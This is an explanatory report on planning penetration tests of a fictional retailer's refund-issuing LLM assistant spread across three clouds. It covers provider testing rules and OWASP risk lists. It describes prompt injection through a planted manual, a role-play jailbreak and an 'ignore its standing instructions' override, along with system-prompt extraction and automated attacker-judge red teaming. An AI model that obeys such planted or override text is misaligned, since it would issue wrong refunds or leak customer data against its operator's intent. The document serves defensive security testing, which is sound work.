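# Penetration testing of language-model systems deployed across several clouds: methods and coverage gaps

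## Language-model systems across several clouds, and the tests run on them

In a penetration test, people with written permission try to break into a computer system, within an agreed scope and time, and then tell the owner how far they got and how. Organizations have commissioned such tests on their networks and websites for decades, and more recently on applications built around large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Some of these applications use models, storage and computing rented from more than one cloud provider.

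Such a test covers the LLM deployment, which is the whole running system, including its code, prompts, data stores, tools and cloud accounts. In *LLM in the Middle*, a systematic review of 198 works on attacks and defenses, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) count user interfaces, databases and the modules that process input and output as parts of an LLM system. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, also include memory stores, monitoring and the human operators. This wide boundary is useful because, as Natanzi and Tang point out, the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent (a system in which a model chooses and calls tools over several steps) that has permission to write to a database. Testing only the model cannot show which of these systems the company has built.

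### Why a system ends up on several clouds

Using several clouds is common. BetaNews' *Managing spending is the biggest cloud challenge* reports on a survey of more than 750 respondents by Flexera, which sells software for managing IT costs. In that survey, 89% used more than one cloud, up from 87% a year earlier. The two most common arrangements were separate applications on separate clouds, which rose from 44% to 57%, and failover, where a second cloud takes over if the first goes down. Flexera's *2025 State of the Cloud Report* (2025) gives results close to the previous year's. Milburn's *The evolving demands of GenAI on cloud services* (2026) reports that in the 2026 edition, 45% of organizations made extensive use of generative-AI services in public clouds, and 73% said they lacked the resources or expertise to manage these environments effectively. These figures describe cloud use in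 general, and the share of LLM applications that span several clouds could be far smaller.

A company may use several clouds because it wants a model that its usual cloud does not sell, or sells only in some regions. It may also want a backup for when its main model is down or over its quota. Contracts and privacy law can require customer records to stay in a particular place. Sometimes a company ends up on a second cloud because it bought another company whose files were already there.

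A fictional retailer has a support assistant whose front end and main model run on Microsoft Azure. A fallback model runs on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. The assistant reaches it through a gateway, a service that forwards an application's model requests to one of several providers. The product manuals and returns policy are stored on Google Cloud, where a company that the retailer acquired had kept them. The assistant also has a tool that issues refunds.

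### What happens to one request

A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The message enters through the user interface, a chat window on the retailer's website. Application code takes the message, checks who has logged in, and composes the text that the model receives. The customer's control over that text depends on the design. Moia and colleagues note that the user of a plain chatbot has full control over what the model receives, while in what they call an LLM-integrated application, code builds its own query from the user's input. The support assistant falls in between, since its code adds the order details but passes the complaint on word for word.

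The code places the system prompt before the complaint. This prompt holds the developer's standing instructions: be polite, discuss only the retailer's products, and refund nothing above a set amount without human approval. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites research in which a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of prompts for certain pairings of model and dataset. Natanzi and Tang accordingly advise developers to treat the system prompt as configuration that outsiders may recover, though companies tend to treat it as a secret. The prompt is also a weak place to keep a rule, because the model may not follow it. A refund limit written into the refund tool's code applies regardless of what the model outputs.

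The composed request goes to the gateway, which holds credentials for both providers. The gateway normally sends it to the main model's endpoint, the network address where the Azure model takes requests and returns text. When Azure fails, the gateway sends the request to Bedrock instead, and a model with different training handles it, though the customer sees no difference.

Guardrails are filters or rules outside the model that check its inputs or outputs. Some are language models themselves. NIST warns that attackers can fool such detectors and that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. They therefore may not provide an independent second line of defense.

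The model's first output may well be a request for information. Application code then searches the retrieval store on Google Cloud, copies the best-matching passages into the model's input (here the returns policy and the kettle's manual) and calls the model again. With the policy in its input, the model outputs a request to use the refund tool, with an order number and an amount. Application code runs the tool and puts the result into the next prompt. This cycle makes the assistant an agent, and it also allows text in a document to trigger a refund.

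Each service that handles a refund writes its own logs, so the record of a single refund is split across accounts at three providers. Anyone investigating a suspicious refund has to combine these logs. Logs that keep the full prompts also contain customers' names and complaints, which makes them another data store to protect.

Each of these programs acts under a service identity, a cloud account or role with its own permissions, rather than a person's login. The application's identity can read the documents on Google Cloud, the gateway's can call Bedrock, and the refund tool's can pay out money. Anyone who steals one of these identities can act as that program from anywhere the permissions allow. On a single cloud, the provider's identity system would connect the parts, but because they are spread across three clouds, the retailer has to make the connections itself. At each connection, a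 tester looks for credentials that grant more access than necessary.

### Prompt injection and jailbreak

A language model receives its developer's instructions and all other text in the same input. Nothing in that input reliably distinguishes instructions, such as the system prompt, from information, such as a returns policy. Prompt injection is input that exploits this to make a model act against its developer's intent.

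In direct prompt injection, the user types the input. A customer might tell the support assistant to ignore its standing instructions and answer only in rhyme. In indirect prompt injection, the input is in content that the model reads. A kettle manual might contain an instruction for any model that processes it to end its answer with the word "pineapple". A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce output that its safety training or policy forbids. A customer might get the assistant to swear, against the retailer's policy, by asking it to play a foul-mouthed pirate.

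NIST defines direct attacks as those that come from the system's main user, and indirect attacks as those that come from a third party who controls some resource that the model will read. The victim of an indirect attack is often the user, like the customer who reads "pineapple" at the end of an answer. A test in which the testers only type into the chat window therefore does not cover indirect attacks.

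"Jailbreak" is a looser term. Moia and colleagues remark that researchers often use it interchangeably with "prompt injection". NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct attack by the user but also lists jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect injection, while Natanzi and Tang allow that it can be a subclass of prompt injection or the goal of one. The distinction still matters in practice. An instruction that makes the assistant refund the wrong order need not contain any objectionable words, so a tester who measures only how often the model produces forbidden content will miss the refund, which is presumably worse for the retailer than swearing.

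Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes rankings of software risks, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for LLM applications, for the third year in a row. Recorded incidents remain relatively few, which could mean that attackers have easier routes or that victims don't recognize the attacks.

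### Four kinds of assessment

Buyers and sellers use "security test" to mean at least four different activities, which vary in what the assessors start with, what they do and what they deliver.

| Assessment | What goes in | What the assessors do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Addresses of systems; a database of known flaws | Run a tool that probes each system and matches its responses against the database | A list of possible flaws, some of them false alarms |
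| Configuration review | Cloud settings and permissions, usually through an administrator's account; a checklist | Compare each setting with the rule, without exploiting anything | A list of settings that break a rule |
| Penetration test | A scope, a goal, written rules of engagement and some level of access | Exploit weaknesses and combine them to get further in | Demonstrated routes to the goal, with evidence, ratings and fixes |
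| AI red teaming | A model, or a system built on one; a list of things it must not do | Send adversarial input, often in many variations, and record the behavior | Transcripts, and often an attack success rate: the share of attempts that reached a stated goal |

A scan of the support assistant might report an outdated library on the web server. A configuration review might find that the identity that reads the manuals can also change them. A penetration tester could use the library to get onto the server, take over that identity and plant a sentence in a manual. A red team would then test whether the model issues a refund after retrieving the sentence. No step looks alarming alone, and a scanner would probably have rated the outdated library minor.

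NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) explains that scanners find surface vulnerabilities, which are flaws that exist in isolation, and may rate each one low even when several together create a serious weakness. Penetration testers look for these combinations. The guide divides their work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. After a successful exploit, testers return to discovery because their new access lets them reach systems they couldn't reach before.

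NIST argues that penetration testing is less likely than examination to find weaknesses in policy and configuration, because testers have only days and avoid techniques that might crash a live system. A reviewer with a checklist can go through every storage permission on Google Cloud in an afternoon, whereas a penetration tester finds the bad one only if it lies on their route of attack. NIST suggests regular scanning with periodic penetration tests in between, perhaps once a year given the cost and the risk.

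Planning a test also takes more work when the system runs on several clouds. The UK government's guidance page *Penetration testing* tells teams to work out with their security and legal staff when a test will happen and whether the third-party supplier has given permission. The retailer has three cloud suppliers, plus whoever makes the models, and their rules differ.

AI red teaming is the newest of the four, and people can do it by hand or automate much of it. In the automated form that NIST describes, one model writes attacks, a second is the target, and a third judges whether each attack succeeded. The first model then revises its attack based on that judgment. An attack revised according to the target's responses is called an adaptive attack. The setup needs only the ability to send queries, so it is easy to run against a rented model. If the judge misclassifies replies, the attack success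 rate will be wrong regardless of the number of attempts.

### What the tester knows and controls

In a black-box test, the testers start with little more than an outsider would have, such as the address of the chat page. In a white-box test, they get the source code, system prompt, cloud settings and a diagram of the system's components. A grey-box test is anything in between. For instance, the testers might get a customer login and a list of the tools the assistant can call.

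NIST's 2025 taxonomy reserves "white-box" for full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). If a vendor rents out a model without releasing its weights, the retailer cannot give them to a tester. A "white-box" test of the support assistant can therefore mean that the tester can see everything in the application and its cloud accounts, while the two models remain black boxes.

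Giving testers less information makes a test more realistic but slower, since they spend paid days finding out what they could have been told in an hour. *How to do penetration tests*, a British government guide, favors speed and recommends giving testers the credentials they need to start immediately, a technical contact, and a separate environment that behaves like the live one. If an organization wants both external and internal tests, NIST advises running the external test first so that the same testers do not bring inside knowledge to it.

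Natanzi and Tang classify attackers by what they can access as well as by what they know. One of their types, the external-content adversary, controls a web page, PDF or email that the system may later retrieve, and doesn't need to log in. To play this attacker, a tester needs a way to get a document into the retailer's store on Google Cloud, or into something that feeds it. A test without such a document doesn't cover this attacker, even if the testers have the source code.

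### When the report lists nothing serious

Suppose two testers spend ten working days on the support assistant and report no serious finding. This gives the retailer's directors some assurance, but not proof, that the assistant is secure. *CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines a penetration test as a way of "gaining assurance" by trying to breach a system with an adversary's tools and techniques, and compares it to a health check at the doctor's. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* compares it to a financial audit, in which auditors check that the process the finance team uses to track money every day works. On that view, a clean result means much more when the company was already looking for its own flaws than when it relied on the testers to find them.

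Testing a language model involves difficulties that testing a payroll server does not. NIST cautions that model evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could find. Evaluations also describe the model at one moment, and a new attack or a change to the model can alter the result. Using several clouds adds another difficulty, because testers may examine one provider's part thoroughly and barely look at the next, and readers could not tell this from a report of "no serious finding". Readers therefore need to know the test's coverage, which is the share of relevant combinations of component and attack class that it exercised.

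What a test with no serious findings shows about the support assistant depends on details that a summary page can easily omit. If the testers spent all ten days typing to the Azure model, the retailer has learned about that model and that chat window, but not about the sentence in the manual or the Bedrock model that customers will use when Azure goes down.

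## What each cloud provider and model vendor lets a tester do

The retailer owns the support assistant but rents the machines the assistant runs on and the models that generate its answers, so the retailer's directors can authorize attacks on only part of the system. Cloud providers call this split shared responsibility. The provider secures the data centers and services it operates, and the customer secures whatever it builds and configures on them.

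Permission to test follows roughly the same split. On Azure, customers may test resources they own, and an outside firm may do so with the owner's explicit written authorization. Microsoft does not grant that authorization for customers, and tells them to put it in the service agreement before testing begins. Under the *Vulnerability Reporting* policy of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs Bedrock, a customer can authorize testing only of its own accounts and resources, and AWS cannot authorize research on other companies' infrastructure. The retailer therefore has to check each provider's rules separately.

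### Why a managed model is hard to place

The split is easy to apply to a virtual machine, a rented computer on which the customer installs its own software. A tester who gets into the retailer's web server through an outdated library has attacked the retailer's software. If the tester then tries to escape the virtual machine into the physical computer it runs on, which other customers may share, the tester is attacking the provider.

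A managed model endpoint is harder to test because one message can involve several companies' systems. Suppose a tester uses the retailer's chat window to try to get a refund above the assistant's limit. The message passes through the retailer's code, and perhaps a filter run by the cloud provider, before reaching a model trained by a third company. If the assistant agrees to the refund, the retailer can enforce the limit in the refund tool, but only the vendor can change how susceptible the model is to such prompts.

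The tester's goal partly distinguishes these cases. A tester who seeks an improper refund is attacking a rule the retailer wrote, while one who tries a jailbreak is attacking a safeguard the vendor trained or the provider installed. But the two attempts can be worded very similarly, and a provider's automated filter has no access to the tester's contract.

### Tests of the customer's own software

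Microsoft has not required approval for tests of Azure resources since June 2017. Customers may scan their own endpoints for open ports, look for common web flaws, and fuzz their applications (send them malformed input to see what breaks). Under Microsoft's rules of engagement for all its online services, customers may even cross the usual dividing line by trying to break out of shared containers such as Azure Functions, provided that they stop as soon as they succeed and report it. The rules do not cover GitHub, which Microsoft owns but has its own process, so testers who reach the retailer's code repository also need to check GitHub's terms.

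Microsoft also applies its rules to tests that start on Azure and target systems elsewhere. If the testers run their tools on Azure machines against the document store on Google Cloud, they have to follow both companies' rules.

AWS lets customers test a list of services without prior approval. In March 2022, the list on AWS's *Penetration testing* page had eight entries, including rented servers, databases and Lambda functions (code that runs on demand). AWS did not let customers assess "the AWS services themselves". Its definition of a security assessment included "injection", which presumably meant injecting database commands, since Bedrock did not exist yet. A longer list from Manticore, a security vendor, adds two services for running containers, but neither list includes Bedrock.

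AWS treats a service's absence from the list as a reason to refuse tests in at least one case. It does not support customer penetration tests of Amazon Connect, its contact-center service, which a retailer might use alongside a support assistant. AWS's *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer* cites the risk of damage and notes that Connect is not a permitted service. By the same reasoning, the retailer could let testers attack a gateway on its own AWS server but not the Bedrock service behind it. The retailer should check the live list before the test and, if Bedrock is absent, ask AWS for a written answer.

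Google's wording is broader. Its acceptable use policy bars Google Cloud customers from testing or reverse-engineering "the Services" to find vulnerabilities or evade filtering, unless their agreement with Google expressly permits it. Read literally, this might stop the retailer from scanning its own server on Google Cloud. A narrower reading, in which "the Services" means what Google sells and not the applications customers build with it, fits shared responsibility better. But even that reading leaves doubt about the retailer's document store, because it is a Google service that holds the retailer's files, and a test of who can change those files involves both. The safest course is to have Google confirm the narrower reading in writing, for a named project and dates.

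### Adversarial prompts

The providers disagree most about tests of the model itself. Microsoft encourages customers to try to break out of AI system boundaries, including by "bypassing restrictions in the system prompt", and lists attempts to bypass a model's restrictions as a way to test its robustness. Testers must stay within their own tenant (the customer's separate area of Microsoft's cloud) or within assets they have explicit authorization to test, and the terms under which the customer bought the service still apply.

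Doing the same week's work on Bedrock could breach the retailer's contract. AWS's Responsible AI Policy, dated January 2025 and still on its website in July 2026, forbids customers "to intentionally circumvent safety filters and functionality" or to prompt models to break AWS policies. The ban covers other companies' models that AWS offers and has no exception for security tests. AWS's August 2025 Service Terms make customers responsible for following this policy whenever they use its AI services.

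A jailbreak clearly falls under the ban. It is less clear whether the refund test does, since a wrong refund breaks the retailer's rule but may not break any of Amazon's. If the retailer has switched on one of Bedrock's filters to catch such messages, getting past it would presumably count as circumvention.

The same policy also requires customers who use AWS's AI services for consequential decisions, such as lending or medical advice, to evaluate the risks and put suitable testing in place. Unless AWS first grants an exception, a bank with a loan assistant on Bedrock must therefore test it without trying to bypass its safety filters, and such a test seems unlikely to be thorough.

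The 2025 AWS Service Terms let customers run benchmarks and other evaluations of AWS services if they give AWS everything it would need to repeat them. A retailer that hands over its test prompts could argue that this allows it to measure an attack success rate. The argument is weak for jailbreaks, because the same terms require customers to follow the Responsible AI Policy.

AWS's ban is in its Responsible AI Policy, which is separate from its Service Terms, so a change to those terms would not by itself lift the ban. *Prohibition on Circumventing Model Safety Features*, a page from ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms, records a clause against circumventing Bedrock's safety filters, first seen on May 20, 2026 and removed on July 11. But the Bedrock section of the Service Terms dated May 11, 2026 contains no such clause, so there may have been nothing to remove. ConductAtlas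 labels its summary of these terms as model output that no person has read, and it has withdrawn some clauses it had attributed to them.

The retailer uses no Google model. If it switched its fallback to one, Google's rule against evading filters would apply, and jailbreak tests would need express permission in the agreement. Google's policy also covers agents.

### What none of the providers allows

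Testers may not try to recover a vendor's model. Microsoft forbids extracting weights, model architectures or training data. AWS forbids attempts to extract a model or its weights, or to reproduce the training data of its AI services. Google's rule against reverse-engineering seems to have a similar effect.

The ban on recovering training data could obstruct a useful test. Suppose the retailer had customized a Bedrock model with old support chats and wanted to know whether the model would repeat customers' names and addresses from them. The retailer owns those chats, and AWS gives it exclusive use of the customized model, but a tester would still be trying to reproduce training data, so the retailer should ask before running the test on AWS. Microsoft words its own ban to cover data that the tester doesn't own or have permission to access, which leaves more room for this test.

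Microsoft also forbids testers to use, access or retrieve any secret that is not their own, even one that has leaked publicly. Testers acting for the retailer may take over the retailer's own service identities. An attacker who found a courier company's key in the retailer's logs would try it immediately, but testers should report it without trying it.

On Azure, Microsoft forbids denial-of-service tests, which try to make a system unavailable, regardless of who authorizes them. It refers customers who need one to approved simulation companies. Microsoft also bars automated testing that generates "excessive traffic", without giving a number. AWS's 2022 policy banned flooding programming interfaces with requests. These limits restrict tests of whether an attacker could run up the retailer's model bill, and may restrict automated red teaming, which can send thousands of prompts in an afternoon.

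A tester who finds a flaw in the provider's own service must stop at a proof of concept. Microsoft prohibits exploring its internal networks or moving on to other machines. AWS asks testers to go only as far as needed to demonstrate the problem, then report it within 72 hours. Inside the retailer's own accounts, testers can keep combining flaws as in any penetration test.

### The model vendor's terms

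A customer that rents a model through a cloud provider usually also accepts the model maker's terms. Suppose the retailer's fallback model is a Claude model. Anthropic sells these on Bedrock under its own contract, which appears in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Under the August 2025 version, customers must follow Anthropic's usage policy, cooperate with reasonable requests for information and refrain from reverse-engineering the service. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that there is "a risk to or attack on" its services, and an unannounced red-team exercise could look very much like an attack. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give notice but accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

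An archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* requires customers who reach Claude through Bedrock or Google's platform to comply with the cloud provider's policies as well. The retailer may therefore need permission from both Anthropic and AWS, since Anthropic's permission would not lift AWS's ban on circumventing filters and AWS's would not waive Anthropic's usage policy.

Even the same model can come with different terms. AWS also offers Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic processes the customer's prompts outside AWS and under Anthropic's own policies. The retailer would still pay through AWS, but different people could see the test prompts.

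Testers have more freedom with models whose weights are published. AWS, for example, sells access to Alibaba's Qwen models and points to their licenses on Hugging Face, a site where companies publish models. A retailer that uses one of these models as a fallback could download it, run it on its own computers and attack it there, subject to the license but not to any cloud provider's AI policy. The retailer would learn about the model's weaknesses, but not about the filters and monitoring around it on Bedrock.

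### When abuse monitoring detects the test

A provider's automated systems can flag a permitted test as abuse. Microsoft reserves the right to interrupt an attack in progress, even if it is part of a valid test. It advises customers to keep their authorization and a description of the work ready, and to send both in reply to any abuse notice.

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may email the address on a customer's account about suspected violations, and may suspend access to a model or to all of Bedrock if nobody replies. A penetration test could therefore end with the customer losing access to a model if that address belongs to someone who has left the company.

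Google can suspend a customer's access to its AI platform or to other Google Cloud services if the customer fails to deal with flagged behavior, or if the abuse is severe or repeated. A customer testing a Google model in the same account as its document store could therefore lose access to both. A separate test account may limit the damage, unless Google treats the two accounts as one customer.

Providers may also keep the test prompts:

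| Where the model runs | What the provider may keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Traffic that a classifier flags | Up to 30 days |
| Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic; AWS staff may review what a classifier flags | Up to 30 days |
| Google Cloud, generative AI in general | Prompts that need investigation after a classifier flags them | Up to 90 days |
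| Google Cloud, models it designates "Advanced AI" | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |

Eligible customers can ask AWS not to retain their OpenAI traffic, and Google exempts customers with one type of master contract from its general prompt logging. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Google Cloud, customers must also agree to share the data with Anthropic. Google doesn't encrypt its abuse-monitoring logs with keys the customer controls. Testers should use invented customers and orders, because real names and complaints could end up in a log the retailer can't delete.

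Monitoring can also distort the results. If a provider cuts testers off after 200 attempts, the testers don't know whether the next one would have worked, and an attacker might return through a different customer account. Ordinary filters cause a similar problem, and AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* addresses customers whose legitimate applications trigger blocks or refusals. For each failed attempt, testers need to record whether the model refused, a filter blocked the text or the provider interrupted the test, because only a refusal by the model shows how the model itself responds.

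Testers who use one model to write attacks on another can also be restricted by the rules of the vendor whose model writes the attacks. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for customers who do security work, but Google Cloud does not support it, so a tester who relies on the program has to access Claude another way.

### The planned tests, provider by provider

The table applies these rules to tests the retailer might want. The Google column assumes the retailer also tries out a Google model.

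| Planned test | Microsoft Azure | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into the retailer's own application or server | Allowed | Allowed on listed services | Needs written permission |
| Take over one of the retailer's own service identities | Allowed | Allowed on listed services | Needs written permission |
| Get the model to break a rule in the system prompt | Allowed | Needs written permission | Needs written permission |
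| Get the model past the provider's safety filters | Allowed in the retailer's own tenant | Forbidden | Forbidden unless the agreement permits it |
| Plant a harmless instruction in the retailer's own document | Allowed | Needs written permission if a Bedrock model will read it | Needs written permission |
| Use a key that belongs to another company | Forbidden | Needs the account owner's written permission | Forbidden |
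| Recover a vendor's weights or training data | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden unless the agreement permits it |
| Flood the service with requests | Forbidden, except through approved simulation companies | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Continue into the provider's own network after finding a flaw | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Several of the "needs written permission" entries, including the one for the planted document, are cautious readings of vague wording. Google forbids customers to distribute files "of a destructive or deceptive nature", probably meaning malware and hoaxes. But a returns policy with a hidden instruction is also deceptive in a sense, even if the instruction only makes the assistant say "pineapple". A one-line confirmation from Google would settle whether the test is allowed.

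The retailer should keep a dated copy of every policy alongside the rules of engagement, because the permissions may change between signing the contract and starting the test. ConductAtlas lists more than a dozen changes to AWS's Service Terms between May and September 2026, though most are irrelevant to testing.

### Gaps that come from permission alone

The largest gap is the Bedrock model, which takes over when Azure fails. If AWS refuses permission, the retailer can test adversarial prompts thoroughly on Azure but hardly at all on Bedrock. Attackers have no agreement with AWS to restrict them, so they can send such prompts through the retailer's chat window, and AWS could suspend the retailer's account as a result.

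Failover can also make testers break a provider's rules by accident. If Microsoft's monitoring interrupts jailbreak attempts on Azure, the gateway may treat the interruption as an outage and send the remaining prompts to Bedrock, where AWS forbids them. The retailer can prevent this by turning failover off for the test, but then the testers cannot examine what happens when the assistant switches models, which is one of the main reasons to test a system on two clouds.

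Other gaps exist because no ordinary contract lets the retailer test the providers' internal systems. It can't check whether a flaw inside Bedrock would expose its prompts to another customer, or how far an intruder could get inside Google's network, so it has to rely on the providers' own testing. AWS tells Connect customers with security requirements to ask their account team for help, and the retailer could make a similar request about Bedrock.

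Customers can get some permissions if they ask early. AWS encourages researchers to contact its security team before they start testing, so the team can review their methods. For load tests of Connect, AWS requires approval at least two weeks before the test date. A tester who first writes to AWS on the first day of a ten-day engagement may well get an answer only after it ends. The report should then list the Bedrock model as "not tested: no permission".

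## Turning attack classes into a test plan

The testers write a test plan before the ten days start, beginning with a diagram of the system. The plan records what they mean to test, and without it they could not report the Bedrock model as untested.

### From a diagram to test cases

Testers use the diagram to make three lists. The first covers the assets the retailer needs to protect: refund money, customers' names and orders, the accuracy of the returns policy, and the monthly model budget. The second covers entry points, where an outsider can supply input, including the chat window, a notes field on an order, and any route by which a manual reaches the store on Google Cloud. The third covers trust boundaries, where something passes from a less trusted party to a component that will act on it.

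On an ordinary website, code enforces most of these boundaries. No code enforces them within a language model's input, so drawing a single boundary around the model would be misleading. The tester needs to mark each place where text enters the input, including tool outputs and conversation history, and record who can write that text.

Next, the tester makes a grid with the system's components along the top and classes of attack down the side. A cell is relevant if an attack of that class could start at that component or do damage there. Each relevant cell needs at least one test case, which sets out the tester's starting access, the steps, the result that counts as success and the evidence to keep. For prompt injection through the document store, the tester might start with permission to add one kettle manual, put a harmless instruction in it, and then ask about kettles as a customer. The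 test succeeds if the assistant follows the instruction. The evidence is the reply, the retrieved passage and the name of the model that replied, since the gateway may have switched models.

Testers who drew up their own list of attack classes would probably miss some. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a post on a Taiwanese technology forum, Eric (2026) wrote down the three risks he thought most important before he looked at OWASP's list. His three (prompt injection, excessive permissions and revealing too much) matched four of the ten entries. He concluded that he had been following a single request through the system and so had missed tampered models and poisoned data, which can do harm long before or after any one request.

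### The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

Testers usually start with the list that Eric checked himself against. The table gives the list's August 2026 edition. For each entry, it includes something a tester might check on the support assistant and the 2025 rank that Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports.

| 2026 rank and entry | 2025 rank | A check on the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
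| 1. Prompt Injection | 1 | Does an instruction in a message, document, image or tool result change what the model does? |
| 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Can a customer obtain someone else's order, from a reply or from anywhere else? |
| 3. Excessive Agency | 6 | Can the assistant do more than its job needs, or pay out without anyone's approval? |
| 4. Supply Chain | 3 | Could someone tamper with a model, a software package or a gateway release before the retailer installs it? |
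| 5. Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Can someone corrupt the documents or training data that shape the answers? |
| 6. Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Can one cheap message trigger a great deal of expensive computing? |
| 7. Misinformation | 9 | Does a confident wrong answer about the returns policy lead to a wrong refund? |
| 8. Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | Can a customer extract the system prompt or the descriptions of the tools? |
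| 9. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Can someone exploit the similarity search to retrieve documents that a customer should not see? |
| 10. Improper Output Handling | 5 | Does the website run code that appears in the model's reply? |

OWASP category numbers need a year next to them. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a vendor of testing software, notes that LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in 2025 and now means Unbounded Consumption, so a finding with only that label is ambiguous. OWASP's own site was briefly out of date too. On August 5, Eric found its main page still presenting the 2025 list as the latest.

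Earlier editions relied on a vote among practitioners. For 2026, according to ReversingLabs, a software-security vendor, the project's leaders also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for their classifiers to sort. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. In Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the leaders say they did not want "one noisy year of data" to outweigh practitioners' judgment.

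Prompt injection would have dropped off the list if the ranking had used incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that companies work so hard to stop injection that few clean exploits reach a public database. This is plausible, but the incident data can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection. The explanation also fits awkwardly with a comment by Steve Wilson, the project's founder, who told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Perhaps companies mostly limit the damage from injection rather than prevent it.

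Another possible explanation is that public vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products that many customers share, so an injection against one retailer's private assistant would probably never appear in one. The voters may also have commercial reasons to keep the threat prominent. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announcement of the list, Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products, describes itself as a contributor. Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, another security company.

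Voters, by contrast, placed misinformation near the bottom, while the incident record placed it near the top, and it ended up seventh. So OWASP discounts the record where it makes prompt injection look minor but accepts it where it makes misinformation look serious. Both decisions may well be right, but the resulting ranks are a poor basis for dividing up ten days of testing. A tester should still try prompt injection early because it is a way into so many other cells.

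OWASP's document also contains a figure that is more useful for planning than the ranking. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes the figure, which arranges the entries in three rings. The outer ring holds the ways in: prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning. The middle ring holds the amplifiers, which turn a small success into a large one: hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses, improper output handling and excessive agency. The center holds the impacts: disclosure, runaway consumption and misinformation. A tester can build an attack chain by picking one entry from each ring. For instance, an instruction in a manual could lead the assistant to put a customer's address into a web link, which the website could then load automatically, sending the address to a stranger.

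But the center of the figure has no obvious place for a wrongful refund, the loss this retailer would probably notice first. Excessive agency is the closest match, and Eric notes that the dashed outlines show that all four amplifiers belong to more than one ring. A tester who starts from the retailer's own list of assets won't miss the refund, wherever it fits in the figure.

### What the other lists add

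OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications covers models used as components of an application. A separate OWASP list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications of December 2025, covers models that can call tools, keep memory between sessions and have downstream effects. The support assistant can pay out money, so its testers need both lists.

The first three entries in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) are goal hijack, tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse. The list links each to past incidents, such as EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. The next four are supply-chain attacks, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory and insecure messages between agents. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) defines the last three. In a cascading failure, one agent's error spreads through the agents connected to it. In human-agent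 trust exploitation, an agent's polished explanation leads a person to approve something harmful. A rogue agent is a compromised one that acts against its original purpose.

Some of these don't apply to the support assistant because it is a single agent and exchanges no messages with others. Human-agent trust exploitation does apply, because a person has to approve refunds above the limit and will probably read the model's summary of the complaint before deciding. None of the ten LLM entries names this attack, although Misinformation covers part of it.

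Both lists name risks without giving test procedures, which OWASP's AI Testing Guide supplies. Srivastava writes in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* that version 1.0 came out in November 2025 to cover what a conventional web test may not determine, such as whether a retrieval pipeline leaks confidential data or whether someone can trick an agent into an unauthorized action. The guide starts with threat modeling and then divides the tests among the application, model, infrastructure and data layers. It has separate test cases for direct and indirect prompt injection, which makes it harder for a tester to try only one and report both as covered. It also covers fairness and reliability, so a penetration tester would use only part of it. The infrastructure tests that Practical DevSecOps highlights in *OWASP AI Testing Guide Explained* include checks for tampered models, resource exhaustion and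 plugins that exceed their limits. Reviewing permissions across three cloud accounts is a separate task that needs a cloud checklist.

MITRE ATLAS groups techniques for attacking AI systems by the attacker's purpose at each stage, such as reconnaissance, getting in or taking data out, and includes case studies of attacks. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, modeled it on ATT&CK, its older catalog of how intruders behave on ordinary networks. ATLAS helps a tester put steps in order and see what might follow a successful injection, but it doesn't rank the techniques or show which ones matter for the retailer's refunds. Invicti notes that an appendix to the 2026 OWASP document maps the ten entries to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, so a tester can label one finding in both systems.

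The oldest of these methods is NIST's 2008 technical guide, which testers usually call SP 800-115. Its four phases still work for any kind of system. Its categories of exploitable flaw include buffer overflows, wrong file permissions and insufficient input validation. Prompt injection fits poorly under input validation, even though it appears to belong there. A developer can stop attackers from slipping commands into a database query by sending the command and the data separately. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that language models have no equivalent, so each defense makes injection less likely but not impossible. A tester who files prompt injection under input validation may expect one fix and one retest to close it.

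Even together, these lists are incomplete. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Resources Library* has a document that maps 51 generative-AI vulnerabilities from four source lists to security controls. None of the ten LLM entries covers a gateway that sends a customer to a second model with different safeguards, so anyone testing a system on several clouds has to add that case to the grid.

### Legal and contractual duties to test

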